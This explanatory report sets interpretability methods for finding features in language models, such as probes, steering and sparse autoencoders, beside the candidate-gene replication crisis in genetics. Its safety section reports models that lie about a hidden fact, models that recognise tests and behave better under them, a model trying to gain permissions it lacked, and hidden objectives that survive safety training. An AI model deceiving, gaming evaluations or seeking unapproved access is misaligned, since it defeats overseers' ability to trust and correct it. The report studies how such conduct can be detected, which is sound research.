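# Targeted and exploratory search for features inside AI models, and what genetics' replication crisis suggests

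## What is the difference between looking for a known concept and searching without one?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Most current work concerns large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers design a training process that adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, but they don't write the rules by which it picks tokens. Anyone who has the model can read every weight, but the weights don't directly show whether the model deceives its users.

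*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to search for features inside an AI model. In a targeted search, researchers propose a concept, such as deception, and look for the part of the model that corresponds to it. In an exploratory search, they first break the model's activity into parts and then work out what each part does.

This report draws on genetics because geneticists faced the same choice between testing a few genes that seemed biologically plausible and scanning the whole genome for associations with a trait. Most findings about the plausible genes failed to replicate, which shows what can go wrong when researchers choose in advance where to look.

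### Activations and directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. *VIAS* (2026) restates the standard definition of an activation, which is the list of *d* numbers at one layer and one token position. Each layer modifies the list it receives, and the model uses the final version to choose the next token. In current models *d* is in the thousands, and a twenty-token sentence in a forty-layer model produces 800 activations.

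Early researchers hoped that each neuron, a unit that produces a single number, would stand for one thing. They found that neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so researchers turned to combinations of neurons. A direction is a fixed weighting of the numbers in an activation. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally. Researchers work on the assumption that features often correspond to directions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this assumption, that some concepts are directions, from a strong version, that all concepts are. Experiments have refuted the strong version for some models. The methods below rely only on the weak version, but they can miss whatever a model represents in another form.

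A toy model makes this concrete. Its activations have three numbers, and a researcher has recorded one activation for each of four answers:

- deceptive answers: (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1)
- honest answers: (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2)

An answer's score along the direction (2, 0, −1) is twice its first number minus its third. The deceptive answers score 6 and 3, and the honest ones score 1 and −2, so any cut-off between 1 and 3 separates the two groups.

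### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a classifier that finds such a weighting from labelled examples. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, use this form to detect deception:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output *p* is the estimated probability that the answer is deceptive. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Suppose training on the toy data stops at w = (2, 0, −2) and b = −1. The weighted sums, including *b*, are then 5 and 1 for the deceptive answers and −1 and −5 for the honest ones. The logistic function turns these into probabilities of about 0.99, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.01.

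An even simpler method needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the examples that show the concept, averages those of the examples that do not, and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

In the toy data the averages are (2.5, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1, 1.5), and their difference is (2, 0, −1), the direction used above. The probe's direction is different, but both sort the four answers perfectly, because a handful of labelled examples rarely determines a single direction.

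The subtraction removes whatever the two groups share, which is why the second number drops out, and keeps whatever differs between them on average. If the deceptive answers had also been longer, and the second number had tracked length, length would have become part of the "deception" direction. Length would be a confound, something that varies along with the concept and can produce the association by itself. The choice of comparison group therefore matters. When researchers lack matched examples, they often subtract the average of the whole dataset instead, a shortcut that *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes.

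The same direction can serve to change behaviour. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations while the model runs, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the operation as:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and the model's weights don't change. In the toy model, adding (2, 0, −1) once to the honest activation (0, 1, 2) gives (2, 1, 1), the activation of one of the deceptive answers. The later layers would therefore receive the same input at that position in both cases, although real steering never produces such an exact match.

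A real model also has a candidate vector at every layer and token position, so researchers have to choose among them. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), they often keep the one that produces the strongest or most interpretable behaviour, which means the reported vector is the best result from many trials. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* was more careful. It fixed the direction, layer, position and strength before looking at any test result, and compared the vector with random vectors of equal length.

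### Sparse autoencoders

Exploratory search needs a way to list a model's directions without naming them. The list has to be long because a model may represent more features than its activations have numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, features can share space as long as only a few are active at once. Older statistical techniques such as principal component analysis cannot return more directions than an activation has numbers.

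A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation *x* as a combination of entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent, with its own direction. One part of the SAE, the encoder, computes a list *z* of how strongly each latent is active. Another part, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a standard training objective, which the SAE has to make as small as possible:

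L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of all the active latents' strengths, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher sets. The right-hand term penalizes activity, which pushes most strengths to zero.

Suppose the toy model's dictionary has four entries, each of length one: A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0, 0, 1) and D = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3, 4, 0) exactly equals both 3A + 4B and 5D. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for 3A + 4B and 0.5 for 5D, so the objective is lower when the activation is described with the single latent D. Training adjusts the dictionary as well as the encoder, and it tends to produce an entry like D when the first two numbers often rise together in a 3:4 ratio.

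The penalty can also remove a weak signal from the inventory because of the setting of λ, which has nothing to do with the signal's importance. If the activation is instead (3, 4, 1), the description 5D + C is exact and has a penalty of 6λ, while 5D alone leaves an error of 1 and has a penalty of 5λ. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.6 and 1.5, so C stays, but at λ = 2 they are 12 and 11, and C is dropped. Some newer SAEs have no penalty and keep only the *K* strongest latents, so the same decision depends on the choice of *K*.

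No concept appears in this objective, so researchers interpret the latents afterwards, usually with another language model. They show it texts on which a latent is strongly active beside texts on which it is not, and ask what the active ones have in common. They can then have a model mark further texts for that concept and measure how well the marks agree with the latent's strength. In early work on a small model, this gave descriptions such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". A plausible description is by itself weak evidence that a latent matches a feature the model uses, since Sharkey and colleagues point out that people can find plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

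### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

In targeted search, the researcher starts with a concept and looks for its location in the model. For example, they supply the concept "deception" with labelled examples and get a direction at some layer. In exploratory search, the researcher first gets a component from the model and then assigns it a meaning. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction, between tasks in which concepts are inputs and tasks in which they are outputs.

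An "unknown" concept in their sense can be a familiar one, such as surprise, because a researcher may not know beforehand that surprise in a headline predicts clicks. Their example from inside a model is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a close relative of the SAE and found a latent for "rabbit" active before the model had written any of the second line, which then ended in that word. The model had selected a rhyme in advance. A probe for "rabbit" would have shown this too, but only if a researcher had already thought to look for that concept at the end of the first line.

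Exploratory search can also miss concepts. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on general text usually had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did. The latents an SAE learns depend on its training text, even when nobody labels that text.

### Labels can enter at two points

Researchers make two separate choices about labelled examples: whether to use them to *learn* a component, and whether to use them to *select* the component they report. The common description of targeted methods as supervised (using labels) and exploratory methods as unsupervised conflates these choices.

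| | Selected with labels | Selected without labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned with labels** | Probes trained at every layer, of which the researcher keeps the most accurate | A probe trained at one layer, fixed beforehand |
| **Learned without labels** | SAE latents ranked by how well they track a labelled behaviour | SAE latents chosen by reading their descriptions |

Ranking SAE latents against a labelled behaviour is common practice, and it mixes the two kinds of search because the dictionary is built without labels but the latents are chosen with them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, describe how practitioners rank latents by correlation with a behaviour, by differences between class averages or by a separate statistical test for each latent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared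 each latent's average strength on prompts with and without some property. They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest gap, from dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million entries, and trained a logistic probe on them. Their selection step is the difference of means again, computed on latents instead of on the raw activation.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the selection step contributes. It tested methods for detecting 500 concepts in two versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. SAE latents picked by their existing descriptions averaged 0.695. Latents picked from the same dictionaries using 144 labelled examples per concept averaged 0.917, and a difference-of-means direction computed from such examples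 averaged 0.942. Using labels only to select latents therefore closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the first method and the last. Part of the gain reflects poor descriptions rather than poor latents, because the automatic descriptions, as Wu and colleagues note, often concern particular words and miss broader ideas.

When someone reports that an SAE "contains a deception latent", it matters how they found it. Suppose they ranked a million latents against examples labelled as deceptive. Although the SAE learned its latents without labels, choosing one this way is a targeted search, and with that many candidates some will track the labels by chance.

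Selecting latents with labels can still be exploratory if the labels record an outcome rather than a concept. In the headline research that Peng and colleagues discuss, the labels recorded how much engagement each headline received. The researchers trained an SAE without the labels, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and only then interpreted those latents. An auditor could similarly label a model's bad answers without specifying in advance what inside the model accompanies them.

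### What counts as safety-relevant structure

Internal structure matters for safety when it relates to potentially harmful behaviour that the model's output may not reveal. Deception is the standard example. Moustafa and colleagues treat it as a mismatch between what a model states and what it internally represents as true, which a monitor that checks only the text can miss. One of their test sets uses models that developers trained to know a user's gender and instructed to keep it secret. If such a model denies knowing the gender, its answer looks the same as that of a model that doesn't know. The relevant structure is whatever accompanies the model's own lying. A direction that responds to any text about liars would not meet that definition, though it could still be useful as an alarm.

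Unspoken awareness of being tested is another example. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test falsely reassures evaluators. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic built a linear probe for this awareness in its Claude Mythos Preview model and found it present between 8 and 17% of the time. When the company suppressed the corresponding representation, some misbehaviour increased modestly, chiefly cooperation with harmful instructions. In the same investigation, Anthropic used an SAE to study cases in which the model had tried to gain permissions it did not have. One of the active latents was for persistence after failure, which is a less obvious target for a probe than security risk.

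The hardest example is a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues without stating it. Researchers have shown that models can behave safely under evaluation but harmfully in deployment, and that this behaviour can survive safety training. A researcher can collect examples of lies without knowing what a particular model will lie about, but would normally have to know a hidden objective already to collect labelled examples of a model pursuing it, unless they had planted it in a test model.

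## Why did most candidate-gene findings fail to replicate?

In candidate-gene studies, geneticists tested genes they had biological reasons to suspect, looking for an association between one or a few variants and a trait such as depression. They published thousands of these studies from the early 1990s on. Most of the reported associations disappeared or shrank to a fraction of their original size in larger samples.

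### How a candidate-gene study worked

Researchers started from a theory of a condition's biology, picked a gene whose protein played a part in that theory, and picked a variant (a place in the genome where people's DNA differs) in or near that gene. They then compared the versions of the variant carried by people with the condition and people without it.

Suppose a team recruits 200 people with depression and 200 without. Everyone carries two copies of the gene, so each group has 400 copies. The team finds 180 "short" copies among the patients and 152 among the others. The odds of a copy being short are therefore 180/220 in the patients and 152/248 in the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. If the variant had nothing to do with depression, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.045. This probability, the p-value,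 is just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the team can report a significant association.

Researchers had good reasons to work this way. Affordable tests of the whole genome did not yet exist, and the older method, tracing stretches of DNA through affected families, often missed genes with modest effects. Testing only a few variants also avoided the problem of multiple testing, in which some of many tests give positive results by chance. For many conditions, effective drugs seemed to point to the right genes.

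### The serotonin transporter and depression

The serotonin transporter gene had one of the strongest biological arguments of any candidate gene. It codes for a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, and common antidepressants block that protein. The gene has a variant called 5-HTTLPR, with a short and a long version, and cells with the short version make less of the protein.

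*Association of anxiety-related traits with a polymorphism in the serotonin transporter gene* (1996) reported that in 505 people the variant accounted for 3 to 4% of the variation in anxiety-related personality traits. Other groups looked for a link with depression and got inconsistent results. In 2003, researchers who had followed about a thousand children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, proposed that the results were inconsistent because the short version of the gene might make people more sensitive to stress rather than cause depression directly. Experiments on mice and monkeys and a brain-imaging study in humans seemed to support the idea.

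The Dunedin team analysed 847 people and found no direct link between the variant and depression. But among those who had experienced four or more stressful events between the ages of 21 and 26, 33% of people with a short copy had become depressed, compared with 17% of people without one. That 17% was five of only 29 people. The interaction between variant and stress had a p-value of 0.02 for depressive symptoms and 0.056 for diagnosed depression.

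By 2018 other publications had cited the paper more than 8,000 times. Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR*, a 2019 blog post, describes the follow-up research. Researchers reported that the variant affected how the brain's amygdala responds to threat, how the body regulates stress hormones, and how well patients respond to antidepressants. They also linked it to insomnia, post-traumatic stress and even a tendency to nostalgia. GeneSight, a commercial test meant to help psychiatrists choose an antidepressant, included the transporter gene as one of its seven. Most of the studies started by assuming that the variant mattered, yet each new result looked like independent support for the original finding.

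Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, did not settle whether the variant affects depression. According to NIMH's *Much touted depression risk gene may not add to risk after all*, one group combined 14 studies and reanalyzed the original data from ten of them, which covered 10,943 participants. Stressful events strongly predicted depression, but the variant did not, alone or in combination with stress. A later meta-analysis of 54 studies found strong evidence that the variant and stress interact (p = 0.00002). After that, a collaboration with 38,802 participants, which had fixed its analysis plan in advance, found no evidence of an interaction. For a direct link between the variant and depression, *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists five meta-analyses with odds ratios from 1.05 to 1.2, three of them statistically significant. If researchers publish mainly their positive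 results, pooling the published results preserves that bias and can make a false association more statistically significant.

In 2019 a team at the University of Colorado Boulder tested the old hypotheses about depression in large datasets independent of the candidate-gene literature. According to Slate Star Codex, 450 earlier studies had examined 5-HTTLPR. The team identified 18 genes that researchers had studied for depression at least ten times, and 16 of these had a single best-known variant. It preregistered its main analyses. The data covered 621,214 people, with between 62,138 and 443,264 in each analysis. The team used eight measures of depression and five of adversity, and set a lenient significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which corrected for the number of variants but not for the number of ways it tested each one.

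5-HTTLPR was not associated with depression on any measure, and its lowest p-value for a direct effect was 0.138. Childhood trauma raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by a factor of about 1.66, so the data could reveal a real cause, but the variant did not change the effect of trauma (p = 0.91). Of the other 15 variants, only one, in the gene COMT, passed the threshold, and it was associated with a change of less than 2% in a symptom score. When the team considered all the common variants in each gene together, DRD2 showed an association in only one of the two datasets. As a set, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. In CU Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), Keller, a co-author, said the results were "a little bit stunning" even to the team.

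Defenders of the candidate genes had argued that large datasets measure depression too crudely to reveal real effects. The Boulder team's simulations showed that a sample of this size would almost always have detected an effect that a study of 1,000 people could detect half the time, even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports had been decided by coin toss. Defenders had also pointed out that standard genome-wide tests do not measure 5-HTTLPR, which is a repeated stretch of DNA. The team therefore inferred it from neighbouring variants, a method that gave the right answer at least 92% of the time in people whose version was known. A weaker objection still stands, because the study concerned depression and did not directly test the claims about insomnia, the amygdala or drug response. But much of the plausibility of those claims had come from the link with depression.

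### The wider record

Genetic associations reported for conditions other than depression also often failed to replicate. *Genetics in psychiatry* (Buxbaum, Baron-Cohen and Devlin, 2010) describes a 2002 survey by Hirschhorn and colleagues of about 600 reported associations across medicine. Of the 166 that had been studied at least three times, only six held up in at least 75% of the follow-up studies.

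That figure makes the record look somewhat worse than it was. A real but weak association, tested in samples with a 20% chance of detecting it, would replicate in about one follow-up in five and fail the 75% criterion. Well over half of the other associations replicated at least once, but this criterion is very easy to meet, since a nonexistent association has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A later analysis gives a better estimate. It pooled 301 studies of 25 associations and found support for eight, so perhaps a third of these much-studied associations were real, with odds ratios typically below 1.25. Two of the eight concerned schizophrenia, and later meta-analyses gave them less support. Researchers then compared the historical schizophrenia candidates with genome-wide data and found that, as with depression, the candidates as a group did no better than other genes.

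Early reports also systematically overstated effects. *Replication validity of genetic association studies* (2001) pooled 370 studies of 36 associations and found that studies of the same association often disagreed, and that the first study frequently reported a larger effect than later ones. Duncan and Keller (2011) reviewed the 103 psychiatric studies of interactions between candidate genes and environments published from 2000 to 2009. They found that 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones. Failed replication attempts had larger samples than successful ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the effects were real.

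Before the Boulder team retested genes linked to depression, Chabris, Hebert and colleagues (2011) did the same for general intelligence in *Most Reported Genetic Associations with General Intelligence Are Probably False Positives*. They took 12 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to intelligence and tested them in samples of 5,571, 1,759 and 2,441 people. Not every variant was available in every sample, so there were 32 tests. If each variant explained just 0.1% of the variation in intelligence, 10 to 15 of the tests should have been significant. If none had any effect, 1.6 should have been significant by chance. Only one test was significant, in an American sample, and the same variant's estimated effect in the Swedish sample was in the opposite direction.

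Published meta-analyses did not reliably separate good candidates from bad ones. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for depression, with meta-analyses for 26 of them and significant results for seven. The Boulder team's tests six years later included five of those seven genes. The best-known variant in each of the five missed even the lenient threshold for a direct effect.

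### The chance that a significant finding is true

How likely a significant finding is to be true depends on three quantities: the share of tested associations that are real (the prior), the chance that a study detects a real association (the power), and the chance that it reports a false association as significant (the threshold).

Real associations produce significant results in a share of all tests equal to power × prior. False ones do so in a share equal to threshold × (1 − prior). The chance that a significant finding is true is the first share divided by the sum of both:

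chance true = power × prior / (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior))

If 1 in 1,000 variants has a real effect and researchers test 100,000, then 100 of those tested are real. With 20% power, the tests detect 20 of them. At a significance threshold of 0.05, the other 99,900 variants produce 4,995 false positives. Only 20 of the 5,015 significant findings, about 0.4%, are true. A significant finding in this example therefore has a 99.6% chance of being wrong, although people often read "p < 0.05" as a 95% chance of being right.

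| Prior | Power | Threshold | Chance that a significant finding is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.05 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.00005 | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 0.05 | 31% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 0.05 | 64% |

Even perfect power only raises the chance that a significant finding is real to 2%, so larger samples would not have made the method reliable while researchers kept the significance threshold at 0.05. A stricter threshold helps far more, although a study then needs more participants to keep its power at 20%. Genome-wide studies used a threshold a million times lower than 0.05.

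By the same arithmetic, each significant result multiplies the odds that the association is real by power divided by the significance threshold, which is 4 in the first row. One successful independent replication raises the chance from 0.4% to about 1.6%, and five significant results in a row raise it to about 50%. But at 20% power, even a real association would produce five in a row only about once in 3,000 tries. A long run of positive results from small studies therefore suggests that negative results are missing.

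Nobody measured the prior, and 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. It would mean that about 19 of the roughly 19,000 protein-coding genes in the human genome matter for a given trait. That may be too low for depression, which turned out to be polygenic, meaning that very many variants each contribute a little, so a randomly chosen variant may well have *some* effect. But candidate-gene studies could not detect effects that small, so counting them in the prior would not make the studies' findings more credible.

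### How the errors compounded

A major reason was that researchers expected individual variants to have larger effects than they do, which made small samples look adequate. If a variant explains 3% of the variation in a trait, as the 1996 anxiety paper reported, a study of 505 people has about a 98% chance of detecting it. If the variant explains 0.1%, the chance falls to about 11%.

For depression the true effects are smaller still. The strongest signal in the largest genome-wide study available to the Boulder team had an odds ratio of 1.044, and a study would need about 34,100 people to detect it with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold. The studies that Duncan and Keller reviewed had a median sample of 345 people, which gives about 6% power to detect that signal, hardly more than the 5% chance of a significant result if there were no effect. A significant result would multiply the odds of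 a real effect by only 1.2. It would also exaggerate the effect at least sevenfold, because smaller estimates would not reach significance in a sample of that size. About one significant result in five would point in the wrong direction. Geneticists call the exaggeration the winner's curse, and Buxbaum and colleagues point out that it is a reason to make a replication study large even when the first study reported a large effect.

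Low priors and small samples explain why a positive result was probably false, but not why there were so many. If 5-HTTLPR has no effect on anything and each of the 450 studies of it ran one test at the 0.05 threshold, about 22 should have been positive. According to Slate Star Codex, most of them were positive.

Flexible analysis explains part of the excess. A team that finds no overall link can look at men and women separately, try another measure of depression, or add another kind of stress. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 5% to 40%. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a systematic review, describes this pattern in studies of interactions between candidate genes and the environment, with modest samples, many outcomes, and effects far larger than expected for a polygenic trait.

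The Boulder results show how easily this can happen without dishonesty. The team ran 32 interaction tests for each of its 16 variants and published the smallest p-value for each. For nine variants, that value was below 0.05, including 5-HTTLPR at 0.041. None came near the corrected threshold of 0.003. A researcher who had run the same tests on one variant and reported only the best result would have had a better than even chance of finding a "significant" interaction to publish.

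Selective publication also contributed. Journals and authors preferred positive results, so a negative first test of an obscure variant was unlikely to be published. Negative replications were easier to publish because they contradicted an existing paper. This difference would be expected to produce the gap that Duncan and Keller found between new findings and replication attempts. Some studies also failed to control properly for ancestry, which confounds the comparison when patients and controls come from different populations.

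These errors reinforced one another. Larger samples would have shown that the assumption about effect size was wrong, but the many positive results made larger samples seem unnecessary. The biological story that made a gene seem promising also made a false result harder to doubt. Buxbaum and colleagues note that for psychiatric conditions, researchers can build such a story around almost any gene, because the gene only needs to be active in the brain.

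### The associations that held up

Some candidate-gene findings did replicate. The best known involves APOE, whose e4 version raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. *Those Evenings of the Brain* (Deary, Harris and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "glaring exception" to the failures in research on intelligence and cognitive ageing. The consistent associations in the 2002 survey also included INS in type 1 diabetes, CCR5 in HIV infection, PRNP in Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, CTLA4 in Graves' disease and F5 in deep vein thrombosis.

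One copy of APOE e4 roughly triples the odds of Alzheimer's disease in people of European ancestry, an effect large enough to detect in a study of a few hundred people. Chabris and colleagues used this association to check the quality of their data. Participants with e4 were clearly more likely to report that a parent had the disease (p < 0.0001), even though a parent shares only half of a participant's DNA. In the same sample, e4 had no detectable association with the participants' own intelligence scores from school. Only the claim about a large effect held up, although both tests used the same gene, people and laboratory work.

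The successful candidates also tended to be more plausible before they were tested. Family studies had pointed to the region of chromosome 19 that contains APOE before researchers tested the gene. In several other cases, the gene's protein is directly involved in the disease: HIV uses CCR5 to enter cells, F5 codes for a clotting factor, and PRNP codes for the protein that misfolds in Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The argument for 5-HTTLPR was less direct. It held that because a drug relieves depression, the drug's target helps cause depression, and that ordinary variation in the target's gene therefore matters.

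If 1 in 10 tested hypotheses is true and studies have 90% power, a single significant result at the 0.05 threshold has a 67% chance of being true, and one successful replication raises it to 97%. Researchers testing APOE and those testing 5-HTTLPR could therefore follow the same procedure and report similar p-values, yet have very different chances of being right. Before there were large replications, a strong biological argument was a poor guide to which findings were true, because researchers had one for almost every candidate.

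## What did genome-wide studies fix, and what errors did they leave?

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests variants across the whole genome for association with one trait, without favouring any gene. *Genetics of Common Polygenic Ischaemic Stroke* describes it as a large series of candidate-gene studies in a single experiment. But geneticists now set a much stricter threshold of evidence for each result and recruited far more people. False positives due to chance became rare, but other errors survived because the threshold doesn't protect against them.

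### How a GWAS works

Researchers first use a chip to read several hundred thousand variants from each participant's DNA. Most of these are single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where people differ in one letter. The chip doesn't have to cover every variant, because neighbouring variants usually pass from parent to child together. According to *Child Development and Molecular Genetics*, adjacent SNPs in a well-chosen set of a million correlate above 0.95, so the variants between them add little information. Researchers infer many of the unmeasured variants from more complete genomes.

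They then run a separate regression for each variant. For height it has this form:

height = a + b·g + c₁·PC₁ + … + c₁₀·PC₁₀ + error

Here *g* is how many copies of one version of the variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and *b* is the estimated difference in height per copy. For a disease, researchers use logistic regression, and *b* is a difference in the log of the odds. The PCs are principal components, numbers that place each person along the main axes of genetic difference in the sample. These axes mostly reflect ancestry, so including the PCs makes the regression compare people of similar ancestry. *Exploring the genomic basis of early childhood caries*, a study of tooth decay, adjusted for ten components, age and sex in each of about 1.4 million regressions.

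With a million tests at the 0.05 threshold, about 50,000 would be significant even if no variant had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole study at or below 5%. For a million tests:

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

The million is an estimate of the number of independent tests among common variants in people of European ancestry. A study that tests eight million variants can keep the same threshold, because most of them nearly duplicate their neighbours. Studies that test whole genes can use a less strict threshold because they run fewer tests. *Whole-exome sequencing analysis identifies risk genes for schizophrenia* used a threshold of 1.63 × 10⁻⁶ for its 30,674 gene tests.

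Finally, researchers test the best variants again in people who were not in the first sample. *Meta-Analysis of Genome-Wide Scans for Human Adult Stature Identifies Novel Loci*, a 2009 study, started with 299,216 SNPs in 12,611 adults. It then tested 52 of the SNPs in 4,275 more people, and 31 of those in another 2,912.

### The effect of the stricter threshold

In the earlier example, with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 20% power, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 5 × 10⁻⁸ raises the chance that a significant finding is true from 0.4% to 99.98%. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, the chance would still be 97.6%. At this threshold the prior hardly matters, so geneticists no longer need a good biological argument for a gene before they believe a result about it.

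A study needs only about five times as many participants to keep 80% power at the stricter threshold. For the strongest depression signal available to the Boulder team, the required sample rises from about 34,100 people to about 172,000.

Early genome-wide studies were much smaller than that, and most found little. The first, in 2005, found a variant associated with age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, using only 96 patients and 50 controls, but that variant had an unusually large effect and family studies had already pointed to its region. More typically, a 2013 study by the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium compared 9,240 people with depression to 9,519 without and found no significant variant. *The Genome-Wide Study of Human Social Behavior and Its Application in Sociology* reports that the first GWAS of years of education found three SNPs in about 126,000 people, while a later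 one found 1,274 in 1.1 million. Small genome-wide studies therefore missed real variants instead of reporting false ones.

Even large studies miss real associations that fall just short of the threshold. *Analyses of GWAS and Sub‐Threshold Loci* examined 52 loci (regions of the genome with an association) that had become significant only in a larger schizophrenia study. Under a lenient criterion for overlap, 28 matched weaker signals that the smaller study had rejected.

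### Replication criteria and consortia

In 2007 a working group of the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) and National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) set out what should count as a replication:

- The second sample has to be independent of the first, and large enough to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect.
- It has to come from a similar population and concern the same trait or a very similar one.
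- The association has to involve the same variant, or one that correlates almost perfectly with it.
- The effect has to have the same direction and a similar size.
- Researchers should begin with the statistical model that the original study used.

Much of the apparent support for a link between 5-HTTLPR and depression would not have counted as replication by the standards of genome-wide studies, because results about the amygdala or insomnia concern different traits.

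No single team could recruit enough participants, so research groups pooled their data in consortia. *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies* identifies a 2007 study by the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium as the real start of the boom. GIANT, which studies height and other body measurements, and the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium came later. In a typical consortium study, each group analyses all the variants and contributes every result, positive or not. This avoids much of the publication bias that distorted meta-analyses of candidate genes.

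### What the large studies found

The number of loci grew with the samples:

| Trait | Earlier study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 180 loci from over 180,000 people | 7,209 loci from 5.4 million people |
| Schizophrenia | 108 loci from 150,000 people | 287 loci from 320,000 people |
| Depression | 17 loci from 323,000 people | 635 loci from 5.1 million people |

The larger height study, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022), found 12,111 independent associations. Together they account for 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, which is nearly everything that common variants can explain. The first three height studies had found 54 loci that explained about 5%, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. The known biology of most of those loci would not have made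 them candidates.

Both schizophrenia figures in the table come from *Genetic Variants from Large Cohorts and Familial Studies Implicate Common Mechanisms*. *Biological insights into schizophrenia from ancestrally diverse populations* (2026) has since added more than 100 regions, partly by including people of African ancestry from a research programme for US veterans. The earlier depression figure comes from *Genome-wide association study of depression phenotypes in UK Biobank* and the later one from *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025). The 2025 paper also reports polygenic scores, weighted sums of many variants that predict a trait, which explained at most 5.8% of the variation in liability to depression among people of European ancestry.

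### Why single-gene hypotheses were badly posed

On average, each of the 12,111 height variants explains about 0.003% of the variation in height. In the 1996 paper on anxiety, the estimate for 5-HTTLPR was 3 to 4%, about a thousand times as much. Even at a significance threshold of 0.05, a study would need about 240,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average height variant.

Geneticists had expected a much shorter list. According to Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life*, Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, once estimated that about twelve genes were involved in diabetes. Asking whether a particular gene is involved makes sense if there are only twelve, but when there are thousands of variants, the answer is often yes and means very little. Yengo and colleagues found that a random SNP, matched for its functional characteristics, lay within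 100,000 letters of a height association 55% of the time. For schizophrenia, Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks*, cite an estimate that between 71% and 100% of million-letter stretches of the genome contribute to inherited risk.

In 2017, Boyle and colleagues proposed one possible explanation, the omnigenic model. It distinguishes core genes, which affect a trait directly, from peripheral genes, which affect it by changing how active the core genes are. Because genes regulate one another in dense networks, almost any gene active in the relevant cells can have some effect on the trait. Most of the inherited variation would then come from peripheral genes, which researchers would have little reason to pick based on the trait's biology.

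Biological reasoning was still somewhat informative. Associations with height cluster near genes that cause disorders of skeletal growth. The targets of antidepressants are associated with depression more often than expected, so the old argument from drugs to genes was partly right about the targets as a group, but it did not predict which individual genes would show an association or how small the effects would be. Candidate genes for schizophrenia generally failed, but *Schizophrenia genetics comes to translation* (Domenici, 2017) notes a few exceptions, including DRD2, the gene for the dopamine receptor that antipsychotic drugs block.

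### A confound can replicate perfectly

Population stratification is a difference in ancestry that is correlated with a trait, and it can make variants that don't affect the trait appear associated with it. Suppose a study recruits equal numbers of northerners and southerners, and the northerners are 2 cm taller because of their diet. A variant with no effect on height makes up 60% of the copies of its gene in the north and 40% in the south. In the combined sample, each extra copy of the variant is associated with nearly 0.4 cm of extra height. With 100,000 participants, this association would easily pass the genome-wide significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

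A second study of the same two populations would find the same association, with the same direction and size, and could meet every item on the 2007 list. Recruiting more people would only make the p-value smaller.

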